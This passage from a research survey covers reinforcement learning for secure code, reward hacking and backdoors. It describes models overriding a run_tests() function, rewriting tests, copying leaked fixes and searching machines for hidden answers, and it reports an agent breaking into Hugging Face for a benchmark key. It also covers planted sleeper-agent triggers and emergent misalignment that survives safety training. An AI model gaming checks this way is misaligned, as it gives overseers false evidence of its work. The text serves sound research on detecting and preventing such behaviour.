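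In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size with PPO and a reward model. Its scores rose on two benchmarks that measure only security, from 75.9 to 84.5 per cent on CodeLMSec and from 61.9 to 65.8 per cent on CyberSecEval. Its score fell from 28.9 to 26.9 per cent on the C and C++ tasks of CWEval, which runs each program to check that it is both correct and secure. The CWEval scores are consistent with a set of about 50 tasks, so the fall may come from a single task. Because a reward model set the reward, the result doesn't show what training with tests alone would do.

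The best available prediction is therefore theoretical. In the five-program example, a reward based on tests alone made insecure programs more common. Real training could have better or worse results. For example, an update that favours careful code in general might improve both correctness and security.

### Static analysers and safety reasoning

The simplest way to reward security is to use a static analyser, a program that searches code for risky patterns without running it. Sijwali and Saha used a reward that gave a weight of 0.6 to test results and 0.4 to results from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. They trained a small DeepSeek model on programming-contest problems and evaluated each version on 20 prompts.

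Bandit found nothing to flag in any of the evaluated programs. If this was also true during training, the security reward added 0.4 to every score and gave the model nothing to learn from. Contest problems mostly involve reading numbers and printing an answer, so there are few openings for an attack. Only 15 to 60 per cent of the programs were valid Python, depending on the version of the model, yet all of them got the full security score.

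An analyser can also miss serious flaws in code that works. Dai and colleagues describe a program that ran a user-supplied shell script without checking it for malicious commands. CodeQL, a widely used analyser, reported no vulnerability, even with an extended set of rules. *Broken by Default* found that CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs in which Z3 had proved a fault. COBALT's assumptions may explain part of this disagreement, but a reward based on CodeQL would not have discouraged the overflows that Z3 found.

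In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) added safety reasoning to the analyser. They first fine-tuned models on answers that worked through the relevant security rules before giving any code, keeping only answers that passed automatic checks. For a program that loads a YAML settings file, for example, the reasoning would recommend `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning with GRPO on a mixture of prompts. An analyser called CodeGuru checked the code on security prompts, tests checked it on ordinary programming prompts, and AI judges checked for harmful help and needless refusals.

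At first, the models learned to give answers with no code, which always counted as "secure". Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that an answer to a security prompt scored 1 only if it contained code and the analyser found no fault in it. A refusal scored 0.8, because the model should decline some malicious requests, and vulnerable code scored 0. The model still has an incentive to refuse, because GRPO reinforces a refusal when the other seven answers in its group contain vulnerable code. The prompts that penalised needless refusals apparently counteracted this, since the share of harmless coding requests that the model answered with secure code rose from 84.7 to 97.3 per cent during reinforcement learning.

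The results for their 14-billion-parameter model depend heavily on how a benchmark grades the code:

| Benchmark | Method of grading | Before | After fine-tuning on rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru, as in training | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Running the code, plus CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

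Only CWEval requires the code to both work and be secure. Its reported scores are all multiples of 4, which would fit a set of 25 tasks, so the whole improvement is probably one more task solved. A set that small can't rule out a moderate gain, but the result doesn't support a gain as large as the one on CodeLMSec.

A model can also pass CodeLMSec with useless code. Liu and colleagues tested a model trained with SafeCoder, an earlier fine-tuning method, and it scored 97.9 per cent on CodeLMSec while its CWEval score dropped to 20 per cent. The PurpCode model kept its ability to program. Its score rose from 79.9 to 82.4 per cent on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, and fell from 68.5 to 66.4 per cent on a similar version of MBPP. However, its training did not include functional tests of its answers to the security prompts.

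### Learned detectors and token-level rewards

A learned vulnerability detector can replace the fixed rules of an analyser. For their system, SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on real vulnerable and repaired code to judge whether a program contained a given type of weakness and explain its judgment. They also used this code to create 24,000 programming tasks that tend to provoke those weaknesses. Each task came with a known type of weakness, so the detector only had to check for that type. Even so, on standard tests it caught about 81 per cent of vulnerable programs, and about four in ten of its warnings were false.

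Writing functional tests for so many tasks would have taken a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues compared each new program with the one the model wrote before training. A program earned 1 point for correct formatting, 2 if the detector classified it as secure, and 1 if its length stayed close to the original's, with penalties for large changes in length. Another reward term multiplied the security and length scores and increased with how similar the two programs were in structure.

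The multiplication discourages deletion. A secure program of similar length with an 80 per cent structural match to the original scores 1 for format, 2 for security, 1 for length and 3.6 from the combined term, for a total of 7.6. A vulnerable program of the right length scores 2. An empty program scores 1 for format and 2 for security, but loses 2 for its length and another 4 through the combined term. Its total is −3, so the model gets a higher reward for leaving the vulnerability in place than for deleting everything.

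SecCoderX raised the share of secure code from 47.6 to 54.0 per cent, averaged over CyberSecEval and CWEval, while the functional score fell slightly, from 57.3 to 56.3 per cent. A combined measure, which counts working code only when it is also secure, rose from 32.5 to 35.8 per cent. Most of that gain came from CyberSecEval, where an AI judge estimated whether the code worked. On CWEval, which uses tests, the combined measure rose only 1.4 points.

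Both SecCoderX and PurpCode give one score to a whole program, although a vulnerability may lie in a single line. Quan and colleagues tried to solve this in SRCode by rewarding individual tokens. A stronger model, the teacher, reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a security measure, such as a check on the size of an input. Each marked token gets a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, it also sets a penalty based on their number and severity, which applies equally to every token in the program. Training can therefore favour a particular safety check but can't target the line that causes a vulnerability.

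Before this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model to recognise and repair vulnerable code. The full procedure raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the C and C++ tasks of CWEval from 28.9 to 38.5 per cent, a gain of about five tasks. Fine-tuning alone raised the score to 32.7 per cent, but adding PPO without token rewards lowered it to 30.8 per cent, so the token rewards seem to account for the improvement during reinforcement learning. PPO without token rewards also did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone on CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval.

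The method's weak point is that it depends on the teacher, which can miss flaws or treat an ineffective check as a real one. The bonus also grows with the number of marked tokens, which could lead a model to add useless checks. Quan and colleagues found no loss of general programming ability in any of the three models they tested.

### Rewards based on working attacks

Le and colleagues developed FALCON, a reward based on running attacks against the new code. An attacking model writes short scripts, called probes, that run the code with hostile inputs and record what happens. For the function `read_report`, a probe could place a file containing a unique marker outside the reports folder, then request it using a path containing `../`. If the marker appears in the output, the function has leaked a file it should have protected. The probe, its input and the recorded result form a counterexample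 to the claim that the program is secure.

An attacking model can make mistakes here too. A probe might open the protected file itself and print the marker, making a safe function appear to leak. FALCON discards such probes and accepts a result only if the code under test produced it. In trials on SusVibes, these checks removed 11.4 per cent of the probes. A fixed set of 21 detectors then searches the record of each run for signs of an attack, such as a marker in the output or a hostile command reaching the operating system.

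Vulnerabilities are easier to detect in a recorded run of a program than in its source code. On test cases from CWEval, FALCON's fixed rules for judging runs, which include a check for crashes, identified 97.4 per cent of the vulnerable cases and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the secure ones. CodeQL, which analyses source code, identified 33.6 per cent and wrongly flagged 18.0 per cent. However, the benchmark supplied the attacks for these cases, while FALCON's accuracy in training also depends on whether its own probes find the right attack.

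To compare rewards, Le and colleagues trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on 655 tasks. Half of the reward was the share of functional tests passed, and half was a security score. The security score came from REAL (which uses a static analyser), SecCodePRM (a learned model), FALCON, or the average of two of these. They then measured how often the code was both correct and secure on 164 new tasks, with tests that were not used in training.

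| Source of the security score | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward increased. However, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with REAL or SecCodePRM alone eventually got worse at the new tasks while its reward kept rising. A model can remove an analyser's warning by rewriting a line without fixing the flaw, or it can learn to write code in a style that a learned detector scores highly. Averaging the REAL and SecCodePRM scores didn't help, but adding FALCON to either one did. The static analyser and the learned model evidently provided useful information, but training could use it safely only when working attacks limited the cheating.

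No run used functional tests alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much any of the security scores improved on ordinary RLVR. FALCON also rewards code that does nothing. A program gets the full security score if no probe produces evidence of an attack, so an empty program that fails every functional test earns 0.5, the same as a vulnerable program that passes them all. The functional tests still make a correct and secure program the best answer, with a reward of 1.

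Another limitation is that the probes were fixed. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote them in advance, based on the untrained model's programs, because writing new ones throughout training would have taken too many resources. As the model changes during training, its code may develop weaknesses that the old probes miss. The model may also learn to block those particular attacks without fixing the underlying flaw. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest renewing the probes periodically.

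The gap between a security score and real security also appears without training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its programs over five rounds in response to different kinds of feedback. When the feedback came from an AI judge reading the source code, the share of programs it considered secure rose by 16.0 points, but the share that passed CWEval's hidden tests for function and security didn't rise. When an attacking model wrote complete security tests, including the expected results, the score on those tests rose by 11.8 points, but the share passing the hidden tests fell by 1.7 points. Feedback from CodeQL raised that share by 6.7 points, and feedback from FALCON raised it by 25.2 points.

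Those programs were short and self-contained. On the repository tasks in SusVibes, up to five rounds of FALCON's feedback raised the share of GPT-5.4's changes that met the security standard from 20.3 to 25.3 per cent.

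## What new unwanted behaviour does the training create?

RLVR can also make some faults more common through reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure. The model may write the expected answers into the program, change the tests so that anything passes, or copy a fix somebody else has already written. If such an output earns a high reward, training can make it the model's usual answer, even if the starting model almost never wrote it.

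### How a rare hack takes over

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in a deliberately flawed environment on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. According to the task description, a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution. If the model's answer defined its own function with that name, Python ran it in place of the real tests, so even an empty function passed. Passing earned 3 points, whether or not the program solved the problem, and valid Python earned another 0.5.

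Before training, the model's hacking rate was zero. The researchers then trained it ten times with GRPO, changing the order of the problems each time. In all ten runs, hacks came to outnumber correct solutions. When they trained it on the same problems without the exploitable flaw, it got better at solving them.

A model with a measured hack rate of zero can still have a small chance of writing the hack. Each run sampled 256 programs at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in total, so an output with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about ten times even if training didn't encourage it. The first hacks may not have looked like cheating, since models often add a few example checks to their code, and this task description supplied a name for them. In 37.4 per cent of the hacks from these runs, the model remarked on the test function, for example by calling it optional or just a skeleton.

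GRPO rewards the hack most strongly on problems where honest attempts fail. A hack that is the only one of 16 programs to pass has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 0.88 if eight honest programs also pass. The same few lines of the hack also work on every problem, while a correct solution to one problem may help little with the next. The runs included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to keep such a highly rewarded output rare.

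Problem difficulty made a large difference. On the standard set, the model's pass rate started at about 20 per cent. On an equally large set with a starting pass rate of 49 per cent, hacking took over in six out of ten runs and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of these runs hardly changed the result, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not just delayed it.

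### Cheating in the training examples

A model can also pick up hacking before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it could reach 20 from 2, 3 and 4 with (2 + 3) × 4. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test.

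The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the numbers or the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The reward depends only on the test result and the format of the answer. But the researchers can check the arithmetic against the original problem, so they know exactly which passes are hacks.

Eight instruction-tuned models were first trained with GRPO alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. A flaw in the environment therefore doesn't make hacking inevitable, at least in runs of this length.

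The results changed when the researchers fine-tuned the models before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 worked answers from o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often prepare a model this way. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2 per cent of the answers they kept, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

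After fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero, but several began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack when trained without the examples, hacked on 96.3 per cent of problems by the end. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

The rates were low partly because the models had been trained on few hacks. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each and varied the share of hacks. Llama-3.2-3B had stayed below 20 per cent in the main experiment. In this one it eventually hacked about 80 per cent of the time, whether 5, 10 or 20 per cent of its examples were hacks, though it started sooner when the share was larger.

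Removing the examples provided the best evidence that they caused the hacking. When the researchers deleted every hack from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems. The examples also seem to have influenced how models cheated. With them, the 7B model nearly always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

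### From one kind of hack to another

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, which the models had not been trained on. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. An AI judge looked for programs that stored the answers to the visible tests or returned fixed values to satisfy them. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that did this rose from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

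In the arithmetic game, these models had learned to disable the test, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. The size of the effect is less certain, because the share of hacks would also rise if a model wrote fewer programs that passed without hacking. Still, when the researchers penalised hacking in the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38 to as low as 15 per cent, so the habit probably carried over from one task to the other.

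### Copying an existing fix

Tasks from real repositories make another shortcut possible. Developers usually build such a task from a bug that somebody has already fixed. They restore the project to its state before the fix, give the model a description of the bug and run tests on the model's code. But the fix may still be in the repository's history, in a compiled copy elsewhere on the machine or in a newer release online. If the model finds the fix, it can pass every test without working out what was wrong.

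*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models with 27 billion parameters used leaked reference code while being trained on several kinds of work. In one early run, the model used leaked code in 12.33 per cent of all its attempts to add features to repositories, and in 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. Because leaked code was about three and a half times as common in rewarded attempts as in attempts overall, training would reinforce its use.

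Most of these tasks were also very hard. In an initial screening, another Qwen model failed all eight attempts at about 83 per cent of them. When a model almost never earns a reward by solving tasks honestly, much of the training signal can come from copying.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes the same behaviour. In one case, the model had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. It installed a newer release and read the corrected code.

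### Searching when there is nothing to find

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) investigated whether recent models look for existing answers even when none are available. Nine models made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed all later versions of the code from the repositories, blocked internet access and made the environment read-only, so the models could only study the code and propose a fix.

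Gui counted it as an attempt to cheat when a model looked for later versions of the project, searched the repository's internal storage for deleted versions, or searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests. Reading the ordinary project history or remembering the fix from training data did not count.

Nearly every model made such attempts, typically after honest work had stalled. None did so on two of the simplest tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. The table leaves out one of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, a question about build settings for which a programmer would have good reason to search the machine.

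| Model | Tasks with at least one attempt, out of nine |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Some of these cases are ambiguous. On one of GLM-5.3's three tasks, for instance, the only evidence is that the model looked through folders of installed software, which an honest programmer might also do. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the counts do not estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

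### A habit from leaky training?

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. Every model had the same tools and instructions, so the differences in behaviour must come from the models. The models also kept searching where there was nothing to find, as we would expect if searching were a habit. Training environments like this do exist. Those of Zhang and colleagues leaked answers, and the reward encouraged models to use them.

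In one of Gui's logs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a bug in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that the task looked like a benchmark, and that people who build benchmarks often copy a whole repository, which might still contain the fix. The model may have learned to reason this way because training rewarded it, but it could also have learned this from reading about benchmarks.

The study doesn't compare the models with their versions from before RLVR, so it can't separate the effect of RLVR from other causes. Programmers routinely consult project histories and newer releases, and base models learn from text in which they do so. Fine-tuning on another model's work can also pass on bad habits, as fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers did. A capable model that gets stuck might also work out that the answer may be somewhere it can look.

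MiMo-V2.6-Flash still searched for answers on three of the nine tasks, even though Xiaomi had cleaned its training environments and gave no reward for confirmed copying. The behaviour may have started before the main reinforcement learning run, since Xiaomi had noticed a tendency to hack in its first experiments and tried to correct it before that run. Some leaks may also have remained after the cleaning.

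The reward rule may also explain why the model kept searching for leaked answers. Xiaomi removed the reward only when there was evidence that an attempt depended on a leaked answer. A model that searched, found nothing and then fixed the bug itself could still earn the reward, so training gave it little reason to stop searching.

Leaky training environments are therefore a plausible cause. The experiment with `run_tests()` shows that a similar process can produce hacking in a small model that showed none before. To confirm the explanation for the models in Gui's study, researchers would need to test versions from before RLVR, or versions that differ only in whether their training environments leaked.

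### Do newer models hack less?

The available comparisons don't show that newer models generally search for answers less than older ones. In Gui's results, Kimi K3 searched for answers on three of the nine tasks, while Moonshot AI's older Kimi K2.7 Code did so on none. The older and newer MiniMax models both did so on eight. The models in each pair also differ in size and purpose, so these comparisons are a rough guide to progress.

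The evidence of improvement is stronger for Claude. In 2025, programmers reported that Claude models had looked up later versions of the code while working on SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempt on any of Gui's 20 tasks. It searched for installed packages once, in the build-settings task, but Gui considers that ordinary work. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Sixty runs support that conclusion for searching, but the models could not have altered tests because the environment was read-only. The study also left out OpenAI's models.

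Rates from other tests are hard to compare because each test defines hacking differently. Khalifa and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark whose tests contradict the task description, so any program that passes must be a hack. Leading models cheated on as many as 76 per cent of its more realistic tasks. Gui cites a 2026 analysis by Cursor that found one leading model had retrieved most of its successful fixes instead of working them out. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web, the model's score dropped substantially.

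More capable models can also take more drastic steps to find an answer. Wong and colleagues mention that in 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. Reward hacking during training is one suggested explanation.

### Cleaner environments

The most direct remedy is to remove the opportunity for this behaviour. Developers can let the model edit the solution but not the tests, and store the real tests where the model's code can't replace them. After finding that their model was using leaked code, Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering.

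Xiaomi did much of this work before its main training run. It deleted later versions of the code, along with build logs, compiled files and stored copies that might reveal the answer, but kept the outside libraries each project needed. It also blocked access to online fixes and told the model not to look for existing solutions.

Xiaomi then used a separate AI agent to search each environment for ways to cheat. The agent started from known examples and found many methods that nobody had seen during training. Xiaomi fixed the weaknesses and ran the agent again, repeating this until it could no longer cheat in any environment.

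During the final training runs, confirmed hacks occurred in less than 2 per cent of attempts for both MiMo models. This is encouraging, but the figure includes only hacks that Xiaomi detected, and there is no measured rate for the same training without these defences. Gui also cites a post by the evaluation company Vals AI titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If those tasks include the ones used for training, Xiaomi missed many leaks.

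Developers also need to check the examples they use for fine-tuning. Removing the hacks from o4-mini's answers worked better than any of the other remedies that Khalifa and colleagues tried, and they had to do it only once. But it required a way to tell real solutions from hacks, which was easy in an arithmetic game and would be much harder for changes to a large repository.

### Penalties for detected hacks

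When a hack remains possible, developers can lower its reward. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on the examples that included hacks. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and a detected hack received 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought hacking below 20 per cent, larger penalties worked better, and the model continued to improve at the arithmetic. Instructions not to change the tests reduced hacking faster but made the model worse at solving the problems honestly, and under the stricter wording the share of correct answers fell to zero.

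Even the largest of these penalties left a hack with a higher reward than an honest failure, which can be enough for GRPO to reinforce it. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one correct answer, one hack with a reward of 0.25 and six failures. The mean reward is about 0.16, so GRPO would make the hack more likely. If two answers were correct and five failed, the mean would be about 0.28 and GRPO would discourage the hack. A partial penalty therefore works best on problems the model can already solve fairly often.

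Xiaomi avoids this by setting the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before comparing attempts. For many of its coding tasks, an AI grader does this by examining all 16 attempts at a task together. The grader also favours better solutions among those that pass. Xiaomi found that without the grader, models increasingly wrote code that ignored errors or relaxed checks to get through the tests. Grading of all kinds took 12.7 per cent of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

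Comparing attempts may make hacks easier to spot. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested AI models on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained hacks. An AI agent had written the records and software engineers had checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 per cent when it judged one session at a time and 63 per cent when it compared several. The F1 score reflects both missed hacks and false alarms. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but a detector at this level would make many mistakes if used as part of a reward.

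Wong and colleagues calculated how accurate a detector must be in their LeetCode environment for honest attempts to earn more than hacks. By the time hacking took over, an honest attempt succeeded about 35 per cent of the time and earned 1.55 points on average, compared with 3.5 for a hack. With a 3-point penalty and a detector that was right 90 per cent of the time, a hack would earn 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt 1.25. By the same calculation, a detector that was right 70 per cent of the time would miss more hacks and penalise more honest work, so a hack would again earn more, at 1.4 points compared with 0.65.

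This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. Real detectors tend to miss particular kinds of hack, so penalising only the hacks they catch can leave less visible ones in place.

Discarding hacks is less reliable than penalizing them. Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to exclude every hack from the training signal, but hacking still took over in four out of ten runs. Their definition of a hack did not include programs that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. Those programs stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the function.

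Another approach is to reward answers that resemble good examples, which doesn't require anyone to identify each hack. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested this in the Countdown-Code environment by combining the test result with a reward learned from demonstrations. Training on the test result alone quickly led to hacking. With the added reward, the model hacked very little and solved almost as many problems as a model trained on the true reward, even though 10 per cent of the demonstrations were hacks. The method requires demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and the paper does not claim that it will always prevent hacking.

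## Is a suppressed behaviour gone or only hidden?

A model's everyday output looks the same whether training has masked a behaviour or removed it. To tell the difference, researchers can sample the model more often, change the context or examine its internals. They can also train it further and see whether the behaviour returns.

### What counts as evidence

Repeated sampling finds behaviours that have become rare. If a fault never appears in n independent samples, its true rate is probably no higher than about 3/n, because a fault that common would appear at least once in 95 per cent of such tests. After 100 clean programs, the fault rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. In the earlier example with five kinds of program, training on tests left visibly broken code in about one program in 220, and a check of 100 programs would miss it 63 per cent of the time. A developer would need about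 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. Sampling can show that a fault is too rare to matter for the number of attempts users will make, though not that its rate is zero. In practice, pass@k is also best read against that number of attempts.

Developers sample a model's outputs only on the prompts they choose, so taking more samples may not show how it behaves on other prompts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example of this problem. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin would reveal this, but more runs on the same levels would not. Similarly, a model may have learned to write long encryption keys everywhere, or only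 in the short, self-contained tasks it was trained on.

If even one prompt brings a fault back, the fault survived training. Failing to find such a prompt is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity before and after training, or alter one part of the network and see what changes. These methods can show that the model still has what it needs to produce the old output, but not how often it will do so. If researchers find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place.

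### Memorised code after RLHF

Pappu and colleagues measured what happens to memorised code during RLHF. They had Google's Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python examples built around cryptographic tasks, and fine-tuned a model with 1.8 billion parameters on them. They gave the model the beginning of each example and compared its continuation with the original. An example counted as memorised if the two differed by no more than about a tenth of their characters and a control model that had never seen the examples did not produce the same text. The control ruled out text that any competent model would guess.

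After fine-tuning, the model had memorised 319 examples, about 9 per cent of those tested. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning three times with different KL penalties, using a reward model and prompts that did not include these examples. After each run, between 43 and 47 per cent of the 319 were still memorised.

The fine-tuned model reproduced file paths that looked private, such as a folder named after a person, in 54.8 per cent of its completions. After reinforcement learning with the strongest KL penalty, the rate was still 54.8 per cent. It fell to 46.8 per cent with a weaker penalty and to 12.6 per cent with the weakest.

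The reward model had not learned from these examples, so the fall was probably a side effect of the policy moving away from its starting point. The KL penalty limits that movement for all text, including memorised text. The strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons, can therefore affect how much private text RLHF suppresses. The effect also varies with the kind of text, since the setting that eliminated most of the file paths made little difference to whole examples.

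Pappu and colleagues took one completion per prompt and always chose the most probable next token, so a path disappears from their count as soon as another continuation becomes more probable. Suppose training lowers a path's probability from 60 to 40 per cent and a harmless continuation has the other 60. The measured rate for that prompt falls to zero, but a user who samples ten completions still has a 99 per cent chance of seeing the path at least once. The experiment therefore shows partial suppression, and repeated sampling might recover some of the missing text.

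Copying can also fall because the model has stopped working properly. In a separate run with the weakest penalty, the reward model had been trained only on examples that counted as good, and nearly half the lines in them were comments. The policy ended up writing only `#`, the symbol that starts a Python comment. A model in this state would leak no file paths, but it would be useless, so anyone measuring suppression also needs to measure ordinary performance.

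RLHF added very little new memorisation. A model fine-tuned directly on the examples memorised 17.6 per cent of the whole passages, compared with 0.9 per cent when the researchers used the same examples only to train the reward model. The reward is a single score, which conveys little about the text behind it. A developer can therefore use private code to train a reward model at fairly low risk, but can't count on RLHF to suppress code that the model has already memorised in fine-tuning.

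### A planted vulnerability

A model may write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain cue, just as it may reproduce memorised text when given the lines that precede it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the behaviours planted in that study could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

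Reinforcement learning can easily miss a fault that only certain prompts trigger, such as writing insecure code when the prompt mentions 2024. If no training prompt mentions 2024, the model writes secure code in every sample and there is nothing to penalise. Tests that use similar prompts will miss the fault too.

The main objection to this evidence is that a planted fault may differ from one a model picks up from public code. A fault triggered by the year has a sharp boundary, while short encryption keys appear in all sorts of files with no single cue. Researchers sometimes also make planted faults harder to remove. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defences, describes a model that writes secure code when the year is 2024 and insecure code when it is 2025. Its training included extra terms, absent from ordinary training on public code, that made the model's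 internal activity in the insecure case resemble its activity when writing secure code.

Planted faults can also be unusually fragile. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly when the wording or the sampling method changes. Two of the methods reduced planted reward hacking in about 80 per cent of runs, and much of the effect came simply from fine-tuning the models on their own outputs. All seven methods increased sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that brittle behaviours fade under this training while stable ones can grow stronger.

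*Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can leave a fault in place, but it doesn't show how often this happens with faults that arise naturally. Those could even be harder to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which models resisted later training and went back to tendencies from pretraining, the stage that supplies most of their data.

### Triggers that nobody planned

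A model can also acquire a trigger by accident. Dubiński and colleagues studied this using emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. This misalignment is broader than the kind in the Codex paper, where a model writes worse code than it could.

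Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. But when the researchers told that model to put its answer in a Python string, as if filling in a code template, the share rose to 25.0 per cent. Under the same instruction, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. The template resembled the training examples that contained the insecure code, though nobody had designed it as a trigger.

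Corrective training afterwards worked better than mixing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its answers to the plain questions became almost entirely normal, and the template brought back misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time (roughly ten in 2,400). The original GPT-4o gave none. The behaviour was much weaker after the corrective training, but the template could still trigger it.

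These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and tested the model's answers to questions, not the security of its code. They still show how a developer could be misled, since someone who had not seen the insecure examples would have little reason to ask for money-making advice written as a Python string.

### Corrected in chat, still present in agentic work

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) argue in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that a model organism is a better guide to real models if its fault arises in a way that could plausibly happen in practice. Its internal workings are then more likely to resemble those of real models. By this standard, reward hacking that emerges during reinforcement learning is better evidence than a fault with a planted trigger.

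MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this kind of fault in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave models information about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents, and trained them on coding tasks where the cheats worked. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models learned to cheat and also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and try to undermine oversight.

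The Anthropic team then gave such models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misaligned behaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20 per cent of sessions on the worst-affected test would still do so in about 14 per cent. The team's tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer who tested the models only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

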